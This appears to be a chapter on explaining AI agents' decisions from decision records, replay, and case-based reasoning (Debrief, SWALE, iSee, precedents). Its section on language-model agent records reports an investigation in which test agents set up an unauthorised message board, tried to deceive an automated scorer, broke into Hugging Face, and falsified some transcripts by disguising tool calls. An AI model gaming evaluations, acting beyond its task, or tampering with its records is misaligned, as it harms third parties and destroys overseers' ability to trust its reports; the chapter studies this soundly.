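The idea of storing reasons along with steps is older and came from research on problem solving. Carbonell (1983) had built ARIES, a program that adapted old solutions to new problems. He found that this fails when two problems are alike but their solutions look different. For example, a programmer who has just written quicksort, a method of sorting a list, in the language Pascal can quite easily write it in Lisp, but not by translating each line. Some of the earlier decisions carry over, such as dividing the list and sorting the parts, but the programmer has to reconsider others, such as whether to store the data in an array or a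 list. *Derivational Analogy* (Carbonell, 1985) compares adapting a finished solution to being handed the Pascal code, and reusing the decisions behind it to having written the code and therefore understanding the issues.

His alternative, derivational analogy, reuses the reasoning that led to the old solution. The program stores:

- its goals and subgoals;
- each decision, with the alternatives it rejected and its reasons;
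- the start of each false path, with the reason it looked promising and the reason it failed;
- the ways in which later decisions depended on earlier ones;
- any outside knowledge that proved useful, and any assumption that might stop being true, such as another agent's cooperation.

Each reason links to the part of the problem that supports it. When the program is given a similar problem, it checks, in order, whether the reasons for each old decision still hold. If a reason no longer holds, the program looks for another justification before keeping the decision.

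Carbonell meant his links to help programs solve problems, but they also help explain decisions. An ordinary log of the course agent's run might contain the time, the size of the catalogue, the price of each course and the scores, and a reader would have to work out which of these affected the decision. With links, the reader could go from "reject course B" to the reason, "B covers two of the four skills", and then to B's catalogue entry. If the college later added statistics to B, a program could follow the links from the catalogue entry back to the decision and flag that its original justification no longer held.

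An agent may already have an episodic memory that was not designed for explanation, and such a memory can lack what an explainer needs. Nuxoll and Laird (2012), in *Enhancing intelligent agents with episodic memory*, added an episodic memory to Soar, a general architecture for building agents. Each time the agent acts, the memory automatically takes a snapshot of the agent's current state, storing only what has changed since the last snapshot to save space. They made recording automatic partly because an agent is unlikely to be able to predict which experiences will matter.

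However, the snapshots omit items that the agent has not used often or recently, on the assumption that they are probably irrelevant. They also omit the agent's searches of its own memory and their results, because memories would otherwise contain other memories and grow very large. These choices are sensible for an agent that uses its past to perform better. But if the agent turned left because it remembered a successful left turn, the new episode would include the turn without the memory that prompted it.

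### Running the decision again

An explainer can also learn from a record that does not contain the reasons for a decision, if it can still run the program that made the decision. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a system that explained the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot built in Soar. Debrief described the pilot's engagements and justified its key decisions, as real pilots do in a debriefing after each mission.

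In Johnson's example, the pilot is on patrol when an unknown aircraft appears on the radar. A surveillance plane confirms that it is hostile, and the pilot closes in and shoots it down. Afterwards, the user reads a summary of the mission, selects the sentence "I started using my weapons" and asks for an explanation.

During the mission, Debrief stores each important decision together with everything in the pilot's state that has changed since the previous one. To explain a decision, it uses these records to reconstruct the situation at that moment. It then runs the pilot's decision process on the reconstructed situation, disconnected from the flight simulator, to check that the process makes the same choice. Next, it removes one feature of the situation at a time and reruns the process. If the choice changes, the feature mattered. If the feature has parts, Debrief tests those too.

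Debrief used seven such reruns to explain the decision to use weapons, two to find that the other aircraft mattered and five to find which facts about it mattered. One of these facts was that the rules of engagement permitted an attack. The user could then ask why the pilot believed that, and Debrief would answer that the aircraft was known to be hostile, that the pilot had identified it electronically, and that the surveillance plane had confirmed the identification.

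The same procedure works on the course agent. The explainer removes one skill at a time from the stored request and calculates both scores again:

| Skill removed | Course A | Course B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 2/4 | A wins |
| SQL | 2/3 | 1/3 | A wins |
| Statistics | 2/3 | 2/3 | Tie |
| Data visualisation | 2/3 | 2/3 | Tie |
| Python | 3/3 | 1/3 | A wins |

The agent chose A because the company wanted statistics and data visualisation. SQL made no difference, since both courses teach it. Python counted in B's favour, but not enough to change the result. The original record contained all the necessary data, but it did not show which skills decided the choice.

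A manager who cares most about Python will want to know how much that preference would have changed. Suppose the explainer gives Python a weight of 3 and each of the other skills a weight of 1, so that the total is 6:

score(A) = (1 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 3/6 = 0.50

score(B) = (1 + 3) / 6 = 4/6 ≈ 0.67

Course B would have won. With a weight of *w* for Python, A scores 3/(3 + *w*) and B scores (1 + *w*)/(3 + *w*), so B wins when *w* is greater than 2. The manager now knows to reject the recommendation if Python matters more than twice as much to her as any other skill. Unlike Debrief's replay, this one changes the scoring rule and not the situation. It shows what a slightly different agent would have done, and the manager can act on that even if the developers never give her access to the weights.

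Replay has several advantages over MYCIN's method of printing the rules it had used. More than 6,000 rules fired in a typical run of the simulated pilot, but Debrief needed only several hundred stored items to reconstruct the situations. Its explanations mention facts about the situation instead of rules, so the user does not have to understand the program. Developers did not have to write a separate model of how the pilot made decisions, but they did have to specify which parts of the pilot's state were relevant and which decisions Debrief should be able to explain. Debrief also kept the results of its reruns, so it needed fewer of them for similar decisions later. By keeping these results, it gradually built explanations of single decisions into a general account of when the pilot does what.

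Removing one feature at a time can give the wrong answer when a choice has more support than it needs. If the company had also wanted a fifth skill that only course A taught, A would have led by 4/5 to 2/5. Removing any single skill would then leave A ahead, so the explainer would report that no skill mattered. Finding the reason would require removing skills in pairs, and the number of combinations grows quickly as the situation becomes more complicated. Johnson also notes that Debrief could miss when a decision depended on something being absent. The remedy was for developers to store an explicit value, such as "unknown", that Debrief could then remove.

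US Naval Reserve fighter pilots tried Debrief during its development, and Johnson reports that they found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour and gaining confidence in it. He does not give the number of pilots or any scores, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. The pilots also kept questioning the statements inside the explanations, which may be the more informative result. Their questions led Johnson to add the ability to explain beliefs, such as the one about the rules of engagement.

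Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, also criticizes Debrief for not stating why some activities were preferable to others. Debrief could show that the pilot would have acted differently if the other aircraft had not been hostile. It could also list an action the pilot might have taken in slightly different circumstances, such as flying closer. But, as with MYCIN and tetracycline, the rules did not contain the reason for choosing one action over the other, so replaying the decision to shoot could not recover it.

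### Making a long record readable

Critics usually object that decision records are too long and too technical for anyone to use. Johnson himself accepted that explanations based on traces of rules tend to fail because they contain too much detail about the program and too little about its subject. The developers of Full Spectrum Command faced the same problem with their computer game for training US Army officers, in which each player commands an infantry company of about 120 simulated soldiers. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) describe how the game explains what those soldiers did.

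The player gives orders to platoons, and the program breaks each order into smaller tasks. To clear a building, it assigns one squad to secure the perimeter and the others to assault the building, then divides the assault by floor and then by room. The connection between one soldier's movement and the original order may be hard to see. Players might conclude that their orders had no effect, or blame the program for their own failures.

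The game therefore logs every shot and every new or changed unit or task, with the time. A mission lasts between half an hour and two hours and produces thousands or tens of thousands of entries. When the player reviews the mission, the program marks nine types of key event, such as a casualty or the start of a platoon's task, on a timeline. The player can jump to any of them, click on a soldier and choose from a short menu of questions about the soldier's platoon. If the player asks about the platoon's mission, the answer might be that it is clearing a building in two steps, securing the perimeter and then carrying out the assault.

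This is one form of the reply Langley and colleagues give to the objection. People organise activities in hierarchies, so an agent can give a short account first and let the listener ask for more. The course agent might begin with "A covers more of the skills you asked for". If the manager asked how many more, it would give the two scores, and it would show the catalogue entries only if she questioned the scores. Langley adds that an answer should contain no more detail than the listener needs to understand the reasons for the decision. The full record remains available for an auditor who wants every entry.

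Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, review a similar method for agents that explicitly represent their beliefs, desires and intentions. A log records all the agent's past mental states and actions. When someone asks about an action, a program selects a belief or a goal from the log to explain it. For example, if the agent opened a window, the program could answer that the agent believed someone was outside or that it wanted to see who was there. The program has to be selective because some of what contributed to an action doesn't help to explain it.

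Choosing which explanations to offer also lets developers control what users find out. Early versions of Full Spectrum Command could explain the behaviour of squads and smaller teams. van Lent and colleagues removed these explanations, partly to keep the player's attention on platoons and partly because they revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. The mismatch had not been apparent to people watching the soldiers. The shorter menu may have been better for players, but the removed explanations would have been useful to someone checking whether the game taught doctrine correctly.

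The fixed menu also excluded harder questions, which ensured that the program could answer every question it offered. Van Lent and colleagues give the example "Why do I need to secure the perimeter before I assault the building?" The program's task knowledge specified the order of the steps but not the reason for it. The player also could not ask what would have happened under different conditions. Langley credits both Debrief and this system with answering such questions, but van Lent and colleagues write that theirs, unlike Debrief, did not perform "what if" simulations.

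Developers can make a long record manageable with timelines, menus and levels of detail. There is less evidence that these features made the agents easier to understand. The Army Research Institute evaluated Full Spectrum Command as a training tool in 2003, but the results did not cover the explanations.

### Reasons drawn from many past attempts

Some agents have no reasons to record. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may react to each situation with the action it has learned to prefer, without planning or listing alternatives. Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew (2019), in *Memory-Based Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give such an agent an episodic memory of its attempts to reach a goal. The agent then explains an action by its probability of success and the number of steps to the goal. They tested the method on two simulated grids, one of which contained areas the agent should avoid.

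An agent can derive these reasons by counting its stored moves. Suppose its memory contains 20 attempts in which it moved north from a certain square and 20 in which it moved east. It reached the goal in 18 of the northern attempts and 11 of the eastern ones, so the estimated probabilities of success are 18/20 = 0.90 for north and 11/20 = 0.55 for east. If the successful northern routes took a further six moves on average, the agent can say, "I went north because that has reached the goal from here nine times out of ten, in about six moves on average."

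Cruz and colleagues conclude that non-experts can understand explanations of this kind. The listener needs no knowledge of reinforcement learning and can easily check the figures against the memory. But the explanations describe the agent's history more than the particular decision. The agent would give the same answer every time it went north from that square, unless new attempts had changed the count.

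The figures also depend on how the agent behaved after the move. Early in training, it might have gone east and then blundered several moves later, which would make east look worse than it is. A direction tried once, successfully, would have a success rate of 100 per cent. The agent also may not have compared success rates at all. If it chose north because it had learned to expect a small reward on the way, the explanation would give a good reason for going north, but not the agent's reason. Langley would reject such an explanation. He argues that only genuine insight into why an agent acted should count, not plausible reasons supplied afterwards. He therefore holds that developers have to build agents whose decision-making is transparent, and that opaque policies learned from large training sets will not suffice.

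### Records of language-model agents

Agents built on large language models would also fail by that standard, because their behaviour comes from training on very large amounts of data. Yet they produce more readable records than any of the agents described so far. A typical log contains the instructions, the messages, and each tool call, such as a catalogue search, with its result. It often also contains the reasoning the model wrote before acting, known as its chain of thought.

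If the course agent were built this way, its log might show the company's request, a search, the entries for both courses and the sentence "A covers more of what they need." Nobody would have to translate the log from the program's internal terms. But the log might not include scores, because the model might not have calculated any, and the sentence is the model's own explanation, which may not match how it made the choice.

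An explainer could try Debrief's method on such an agent by restoring the log up to the decision, changing one item and letting the model continue. The explainer would have to supply the stored search results instead of searching again, for the same reason that Debrief disconnected the pilot from the simulator. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single rerun is weak evidence. If the agent picked course A in 19 of 20 reruns of the original request, but in only 6 of 20 when the request stressed Python, the emphasis would clearly matter. If the figures were 19 and 17, the difference could easily be due to chance.

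Investigators can learn from these logs on a large scale. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, examine the records on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

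The test was designed for the agents to work in isolation. The records show that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The design was therefore a poor guide to what happened and gave no indication of the motive.

Wijk and colleagues concluded from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that the attack grew out of the agents' efforts to deceive the automated scorer, and that looking for the answers to the test was probably not the main reason for it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set, and they had already worked out how to produce the answers the test expected. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. They lacked information about the scorer, and much of their discussion before the attack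 was about ways to deceive it. The agents also recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They joined in because they thought it would help the shared effort, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

What the agents already had, what they believed they needed and what they spent their time on all support this conclusion. It is therefore stronger than an explanation based only on one agent's chain of thought, although Wijk and colleagues say only that the attack "seemed" to have this motive.

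The investigation also shows how serious the objection about length has become. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. The results depended on the search criteria. One automated search found that at least 20 per cent of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at around 50 per cent. The agents' language could also be misleading. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" to mean a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

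In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record by making a tool call look like something else. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests of this, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not human readers. But more skilful tampering would have been harder to detect, and the researchers could not rule out having missed some. A decision record is good evidence only if the agent cannot change it, which was not a concern with any of the earlier systems.

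Other gaps came from limited data. A small fraction of the agents' activity was missing, and the investigators did not know why many runs ended at the same time early on 12 July. They also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers, so they could not test their account of the model's motives by rerunning its decisions under altered conditions.

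The agents were mistaken about the scorer. They expected it to read their actions, but apparently not their reasoning, in which they discussed cheating openly. The transcripts show that they acted on this assumption, but not where it came from. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have acquired it in training or from reading the paper that describes the test. The agreed scope of the investigation did not include how the behaviour arose in training, and records of the test runs alone could not have shown this.

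## Building an explanation by adapting an earlier one

People who have to explain an event without a record of its cause often remember a similar event and try its explanation on the new one. In the 1980s, researchers at Yale University built SWALE, a program that works this way. Each case in its memory is an explanation of a past event.

The SWALE program is named after Swale, the best three-year-old racehorse of 1984, who was found dead in his stall a few days after a major victory. Nobody ever discovered why. Schank and Leake (1989), in *Creativity and Learning in a Case-Based Explainer*, describe how SWALE explained the death. Alex Kass, David Leake and Chris Owens built the program, with Roger Schank and Chris Riesbeck as advisers. According to the SWALE Project's *Creativity by Case-Based Reasoning (CBR)*, the later book *Inside Case-Based Explanation* includes a simplified version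 of the program's code for teaching. The book also contains Ram's *AQUA* (1993), a chapter on how questions can drive the process of explanation.

SWALE stores its explanations as explanation patterns, which are general enough for it to adapt to new events. One pattern, "killed for the insurance money", includes the anomaly it explains (an untimely death) and a chain of beliefs that would make the death less surprising: the beneficiary dislikes the policyholder and wants money, the money comes only if the policyholder dies, and so the beneficiary kills him. The rest of the pattern consists of signs that it probably applies (heavy insurance, unloving relatives), signs that it is worth trying even if it doesn't fit directly (a rich victim), a rule of thumb, and a list of deaths it has already explained.

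Because the pattern includes the whole chain, a program can replace one link and keep the others. Swale was under-insured, so his owners had little reason to kill him for the insurance money, but the owner of a rival horse might have had a motive. Schank and Leake give this substitution as an example, although they had not yet implemented it.

### From a runner's death to a racehorse's

The researchers gave SWALE the facts of the story in a formal notation. The program compared them with its outline of a racehorse's life, in which the horse races for a few years, spends a few more at a stud farm and then dies. Swale's victory fitted the outline, but his death came too early. SWALE classified the death as a premature event, one of 14 types of anomaly it could recognise.

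SWALE then searched the patterns stored under premature deaths, starting with those closest to racehorses. One pattern was that animals sometimes get run over, but people supervise racehorses too carefully for that. Next, the program looked for something unusual about Swale that might be connected with his death. A successful racehorse is in better physical condition than most, and under "death" and "high physical condition" the program found the case of Jim Fixx, a runner who died when jogging overtaxed a hereditary heart defect.

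The Fixx pattern failed its first check because joggers are normally human. The check also showed which link had failed, so SWALE kept the rest of the chain and looked for another habit that would have made Swale run. It found two habits, racing and eating oats, and only racing would have made him run.

| Link in the chain | Jim Fixx | Swale | Pattern stored afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Jogging | Horse racing | Any habit of physical exertion |
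| Effect of the habit | Running raised his exertion | Running raised his exertion | Exertion rises |
| Weakness | Heart defect | Heart defect (assumed) | Heart defect |
| Result | Heart attack and death | Heart attack and death | Heart attack and death |

Nothing in SWALE's memory contradicted the new explanation, but nothing confirmed the heart defect either, so the program searched folklore and retrieved the old wives' tale that too much sex will kill you. Racehorses do not breed until they retire to stud, so SWALE replaced sex with the thought of it. This led to three more explanations: Swale became depressed and killed himself, he had an accident while distracted, or the excitement gave him a heart attack. The program ruled out suicide on the assumption that animals cannot anticipate the effects of dying, and an accident because of the supervision. Excitement was possible, but SWALE had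 no evidence of it and did have evidence that Swale ran, so it chose the explanation adapted from Fixx.

Finally, SWALE compared the two deaths, found that jogging and racing are both forms of physical exertion, and stored a pattern that covers both. When the researchers gave it the story of another racehorse, Last Chance Louie, who died a few weeks after the Kentucky Derby, it tried this pattern first and applied it unchanged. Apart from anomaly detection, the process closely follows the CBR cycle of retrieving, reusing, revising and retaining a case.

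### How goals decide what counts as a good explanation

Before SWALE accepted the heart attack explanation, it checked whether the explanation was detailed enough for a detective, who would need to know whether the death was natural, accidental or criminal. Leake (1995) argues in *Abduction, Experience, and Goals* that an explanation has to be plausible, but that its ultimate value depends on whether it provides the information the explainer needs.

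In his example, a man named John breaks into a cash machine. John needed money to repay a loan shark, and the bank had sent its security camera away for repair. Both explanations may be true. A childhood friend who wonders what drove John to crime needs to hear about the debt, while a bank officer who wonders how the robbery succeeded needs to hear about the camera. Someone who had expected John's associate Mark to commit the robbery needs to hear that Mark was ill.

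An explanation of a surprising event also has to show why the explainer expected something else. Schank and Leake imagine a diner who has a bad meal at a restaurant that a guide recommended. An incompetent chef would explain the meal. But if the diner learns that the guide always praises its advertisers, she also knows why she was wrong and can discount such praise in future.

Leake implemented these ideas in ACCEPTER, a successor to SWALE that he also describes in his book *Evaluating Explanations*. ACCEPTER can evaluate an explanation by its usefulness for six tasks: resolving an anomaly, predicting events, preventing them, repairing something, assigning blame and assigning responsibility. The explanation "This make of car often breaks down" is enough for a buyer who wants to avoid breakdowns, but not for a mechanic. The task also guides the search for an explanation. If the task is prediction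 and the causes found so far come too late to be useful, ACCEPTER extends the explanation to earlier causes.

By this standard, a complete decision record is only raw material for an explanation, because a manager and an auditor need different parts of it.

### Comparison with chaining rules

Leake compares his approach with backward chaining, the more usual way of automating abduction. Abduction means reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would make it unsurprising. In backward chaining, a program works backwards through its rules, much as MYCIN did, from the surprising fact to things it already knows or can assume.

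The number of possible chains grows quickly with their length. If every event had ten possible causes, a program that traced causes back five steps would have to consider 10⁵ = 100,000 chains. A program that starts from the Fixx case already has most of its chain and only has to repair the link that failed. *Adaptation-Based Explanation* describes ABE, another successor to SWALE that also reuses past explanations to reduce the work.

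The approaches also differ in how they choose between explanations. Many chaining programs choose the one with the fewest assumptions, but Leake points out that two ordinary assumptions may be more likely than one strange one. For example, two independent assumptions that each have a probability of 0.5 are both true with a probability of 0.25, while a single strange assumption might have a probability of only 0.01. ACCEPTER gives most weight to whether an explanation applied to similar events in the past. It also checks each link against what usually happens, and counts assumptions only to break a tie.

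### Explaining with incomplete knowledge

Leake's stronger argument for reusing explanations, beyond saving time, is that nobody can write down complete rules for the everyday world, so even a slower program couldn't be sure of finding the right answer. In an example he borrows from the computer scientist John McCarthy, the rule that a car starts when the driver turns the ignition depends on endless conditions, including that there is no potato in the tailpipe. A program that treats its explanations as proofs needs all those conditions, while a case-based explainer treats them as plausible and reuses them in circumstances similar to those where they worked before.

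Adapting an earlier explanation can compensate for gaps in a program's rules. Suppose a fault affects only cars with a certain engine layout, and the rules do not mention layout. If a car breaks down, the most similar earlier breakdown is likely to involve a similar car, probably with the same layout. The program can then reuse the right explanation without knowing that the layout matters. A program that had turned the first breakdown into a rule for all cars would apply that rule too widely. Leake therefore recommends storing the specific explanation and generalising it only when a new event requires it.

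Adapting a case can also explain events that a general rule would miss. SWALE had a case about the singer Janis Joplin, who turned to drugs under the stress of stardom and died of an accidental overdose. A rule that stress and access to drugs can lead to an overdose does not fit a horse. SWALE kept only the overdose and used its knowledge that racehorses sometimes receive performance-enhancing drugs to suggest that an overdose of one of these had killed Swale.

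This is a good argument for using old cases to find hypotheses, but it depends on similar events having similar causes, and on the program recognising which similarities matter. Leake also cites psychological experiments in which people tended to favour explanations modelled on earlier ones. These experiments support SWALE as an account of how people think, but the explanations people favour may still be wrong.

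### When an old explanation does not fit

The main risk is that the program will force an old explanation onto a new event. SWALE's repairs can turn almost any pattern into a story about a horse, as the old wives' tale shows. This was partly deliberate, because Schank and Leake were interested in creativity as well as explanation and considered misapplying patterns on purpose to produce new ideas. They admit that some of the results are fanciful. This does little harm if someone tests the ideas before relying on them.

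However, SWALE's own test of explanations was weak. It could accept an explanation it could not confirm, as long as the explanation did not conflict with its stored knowledge. The less knowledge it had about an event, the fewer explanations it could reject. The method is therefore worst at catching its mistakes when causal knowledge is incomplete, which is also when it is most useful.

If SWALE was wrong to assume a heart defect, the mistake could spread to later explanations. SWALE marked the defect as an assumption while checking the explanation. After accepting the explanation, it added the explanation's beliefs to its memory and used them to build the general pattern. It then explained Last Chance Louie's death using that pattern, which was drawn from one known heart defect and one guess. Nobody knows what killed Swale, so we can't tell whether the guess was right.

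### What the method needs before it can explain an agent

SWALE explained events in the world, not its own decisions. Its account of Swale's death as a heart attack does not show why the program chose that explanation over suicide. Schank and Leake could explain that choice because they had a trace of the run, a decision record of the kind described in the previous section.

An agent's decision is also an event, so an explainer could apply SWALE's method to it. The explainer would need a description of the decision, including at least the agent's input and output, and a collection of explanations suited to such decisions. It would also have to test an adapted explanation against what the agent did, because a plausible explanation may be false.

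In the earlier safety certificates example, the explainer only had to check the catalogue to confirm that no course covered everything the manager wanted. But suppose a bug had removed Python from her request before the agent calculated the scores. The agent would have given A 3/3 and B 1/3 and still recommended A. The catalogue check would succeed even though the agent had never looked for Python. To find the bug, the explainer would need the request as the agent had processed it.

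### Retrieving explanations for a classifier

In *Knowledge-based XAI through CBR*, Weber, Shrestha and Johs (2021) use CBR to explain the decisions of other AI systems. They argue that people need more varied information to understand a decision than a system needs to make it accurately. A model that has learned to approve loans may contain nothing about why lenders care about debt, just as MYCIN's rule about tetracycline contained nothing about teeth. They therefore take explanations from experts and other sources outside the model.

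In each case, the problem is the agent's input and output, and the solution is an "explanation category", an explanation that can apply to many decisions. In a loan example, the input is the applicant's job stability, credit score and ratio of debt payments to income. If a neural network accepts an applicant with no job and an excellent credit score, the right category is that excellent credit makes up for having no job. To explain a new decision, the program finds the most similar cases and uses their categories to choose one. Unlike SWALE, it does not adapt the explanation it retrieves.

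The input and output often do not provide enough information to choose correctly. Weber and colleagues therefore add features that reflect knowledge of the subject, such as whether the network approved a loan despite very high debt. They tested this on three kinds of data, each time leaving one case out and trying to retrieve its category from the others:

| Agent's task | Cases | Explanation categories | Correct before adding features | Best result after |
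|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject a loan | 54 | 15 | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| Decide whether an image shows a dog | 120 | 12 | 24.2% | 36.7% |
| Recommend articles to cite | 100 | 2 | 63.4% | 72.6% |

The features helped in all three tests, but the results are far too weak for a user to rely on. Even the best loan program chose the wrong explanation about a third of the time. The gain there was about seven decisions, and Weber and colleagues had tried 29 features on the same small set of cases, so some of the gain may be due to chance. They call the improvements modest and leave tests with people for future work.

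The tests also measured whether the program chose the expected category, not whether that category described the agent's reasoning. For the loans, the researchers wrote the categories using online sources and their own knowledge of credit assessment. For the images, they used an automatic measure of similarity instead of an expert to determine which explanation was correct. A neural network could reject an applicant for a reason that no category covers, and the program would still have to choose one. The method can offer a reason why a decision makes sense, but a further check is needed to show that this reason caused the decision.

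### Retrieving a way to explain

The iSee project uses CBR to help developers choose an explanation method. Researchers have produced so many methods that a developer may not know which one suits a particular system and its users. *iSee* (Caro-Martínez, Recio-García and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that can combine methods from a catalogue of 67 into an "explanation strategy". The platform's cases are past experiences of explaining AI systems.

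Each case has a description, a solution and an outcome. The description covers the AI model, its data, the people who use it and the questions they want answered. The solution is the explanation strategy, and the outcome is how users evaluated it. A developer with a new system enters only a description, and iSee retrieves cases with similar descriptions.

Suppose the developers of a course recommender want to help managers who ask "Why A and not B?" The iSee platform might find a film recommender whose users asked the same kind of question, and suggest the strategy that worked there. If part of that strategy works only with a different type of model, iSee looks for a replacement, and the developers can make further changes by hand. Managers then use the strategy through a chatbot and give feedback, which iSee summarises for the developers. If the developers agree to share the experience,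 it becomes a case for others to reuse.

The retrieved case only helps the developers choose a method, which then has to examine the agent to explain why it recommended course A. This avoids reusing an old explanation of one decision for another, but a method that suited the film recommender may still be wrong for the course agent.

Caro-Martínez and colleagues assume that similar strategies will satisfy users with similar needs. They compare iSee with other tools by what each offers. For example, one earlier guide helps developers choose one of seven methods, while iSee uses more features of the situation and can combine methods. This comparison shows that iSee has a wider choice but does not test whether it chooses better. Researchers could test the assumption by giving some users the strategy that iSee retrieved and others a standard one, without telling them which they had, and comparing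 how well each group understood the system.

iSee's built-in evaluation comes from end users, who can judge whether an explanation was clear and answered their question, but usually not whether it was true of the model. If a method produced convincing but false explanations, users might rate it highly, and iSee could then recommend it to the next developer, much as SWALE reused an explanation based on a heart defect that nobody had confirmed.

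## Explaining a decision by showing a similar case

A program can also explain a decision by showing a precedent, a past case whose outcome supports the decision. The past case serves as the explanation, so nobody has to write one in advance, as people did for SWALE's patterns. The user compares the past case with the new one and judges whether the similarities matter, so the explanation depends heavily on which case the program shows.

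The first argument for explaining decisions with precedents is that people already reason from them. The loan consultant in Aamodt and Plaza's example refuses credit because he remembers a similar company, and lawyers argue from earlier judgments. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, add that past cases are usually undisputed facts, so they can persuade a user who distrusts the program and would not accept an abstract rule. The explanation also stays simple when the system is complicated, because a past case with five attributes fills five lines whether the system has ten rules or millions of parameters.

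Precedents are most informative when the system itself uses CBR, because it can then show the case on which it based its decision.

### Five goals of explanation

Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt classify explanations by what the user wants from them. Their framework appears in the 2005 journal issue that Leake and McSherry introduced, and *KLEOR* (Cummins and Bridge, 2006) summarises its five goals.

- Transparency, or how the system found its answer, is the reason why the open-source CBR tool myCBR records each step of its similarity calculations. Roth-Berghofer and Bahls, in *Explanation Capabilities of the Open Source Case-Based Reasoning Tool myCBR*, show a search for a used car with a mileage of 20,000. The user can see that myCBR rated a car with a mileage of 18,940 as a 100 per cent match on this attribute, presumably because no buyer would object to the lower figure.
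- Justification, or why the answer is a good one, is what the manager gets from the case of a similar company that was pleased with course A.
- Relevance means justifying the system's strategy, such as its choice of questions. McSherry explains a question by how well the answer will separate the cases that still compete. A course agent could ask "Do you need Python?" because the remaining clients who needed it took B and the others took A.
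- Conceptualisation means clarifying terms that the user may not know. A developer can give myCBR a short description of a concept, such as a car manufacturer, which appears when the user points at an entry in the results.
- Learning means improving the user's understanding of the subject. Cummins and Bridge use the example of a program that predicts whether people who have been drinking are over the legal limit for driving. If the program supports an "under the limit" prediction with the case of a lighter person who was also under it, the user can learn that lighter people are more likely to be over.

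Cummins and Bridge designed their program for justification. A precedent shown without comment does not explain why the program rated it as similar to the current case. Nugent and Cunningham point out that a similarity measure can contain a lot of expert knowledge, so a novice may not see why a well-chosen case is relevant.

### How a program finds the most similar case

Cummins and Bridge use a standard method, which compares two cases one attribute at a time and takes a weighted average:

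Sim(X, Q) = Σ wₐ × simₐ(X, Q) / Σ wₐ

X is a past case and Q is the new one, called the query. Their similarity on attribute *a* is simₐ, which ranges from 0 to 1, and wₐ is the attribute's weight. For an attribute with named values, such as gender, simₐ is 1 if the values match and 0 if they differ. For a numeric attribute, simₐ is 1 minus the ratio of the difference between the two values to the attribute's range. If body weights range from 50 to 110 kg, for example, the similarity of 80 kg and 74 kg is 1 − 6/60 = 0.90.

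Developers can refine these measures with knowledge of the subject. For example, the drinkers' last meals have a natural order: none, snack, lunch and full meal. If similarity is based on the number of steps between two meals in this order, "none" has a similarity of 2/3 to "snack" and 1/3 to "lunch". A simple test for equality would give 0 for both.

Requests for training are sets of skills, so a course agent can use a simpler measure, the number of skills that two requests share divided by the number of skills in either. Suppose a new version of the agent has two past requests in its case base and has to compare them with the current request for SQL, statistics, data visualisation and Python:

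| Past request | Course taken | Shared skills | Skills in either request | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, statistics, data visualisation, reporting | A | 3 | 5 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| SQL, Python | B | 2 | 4 | 2/4 = 0.50 |

The agent retrieves the request for SQL, statistics, data visualisation and reporting, and recommends course A.

This result depends heavily on the measure. If the catalogue lists ten skills and the agent treats each as a yes-or-no attribute with equal weight, both past requests match the new one on eight skills out of ten and score 0.80. They tie because this measure also counts skills that neither company wanted as matches. Changing the weights can reverse the order. If Python counts double in the original measure, the request that led to A scores 3/6 = 0.50 and the request that led to B scores 3/5 = 0.60. The agent would then recommend B and support it with a different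 precedent, which might look just as convincing. A manager who sees only the retrieved case cannot tell how close the alternatives were.

Many systems retrieve several cases and predict the outcome by a vote weighted by similarity. Cummins and Bridge describe a drinker whose three nearest cases are two people over the limit, each with a similarity of 0.40, and one person under it, with a similarity of 0.75. The system predicts "over" by 0.80 to 0.75. Showing the most similar person would contradict this prediction, while showing either of the others would support it but hide how uncertain it was. Cummins and Bridge suggest showing a case for each outcome when the vote is this close.

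### When a similar case is good evidence

In a 2022 position paper, Jonathan Dodge argued that developers should not explain a system with cases unless the system works by finding nearest neighbours or something similar. Part of his evidence was a study by Binns and colleagues, in which people judged case-based explanations unfavourably when asked about the fairness of automated decisions. Leake wrote *Case-Based Explanation* in reply to Dodge.

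One of those explanations was for a driver whom an insurer had refused a cheap rate. It described Claire, a previous customer aged 38 with 18 years of driving experience, who drove 850 miles a month, sometimes broke the speed limit and had an accident the following year. Leake thinks that people were right to be sceptical of this. Accidents depend so much on chance that one driver may have an accident while a similar driver has none, and CBR works only where similar problems tend to have similar solutions. He expects CBR to do better at tasks such as estimating house prices.

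Part of Dodge's argument still holds despite this reply, because many decisions that people want explained concern risks like Claire's. For such decisions, a count of outcomes in similar cases would be better evidence than a single story. If 300 of 1,000 similar drivers had accidents, compared with 100 of 1,000 drivers overall, the insurer would have a reason for its price even though most similar drivers had none.

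Dodge also objected that a past case does not prove anything about a new one. Leake agrees, but argues that a past case can still give some assurance if its outcome was correct and similar cases in that subject usually have similar outcomes. The user also needs to know whether the case base covers problems like hers. Some participants in the insurance study doubted that it did, and a single example could not have reassured them. Dodge's other objections include one about the privacy of people such as Claire.

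### Why the most similar case may not be the most convincing

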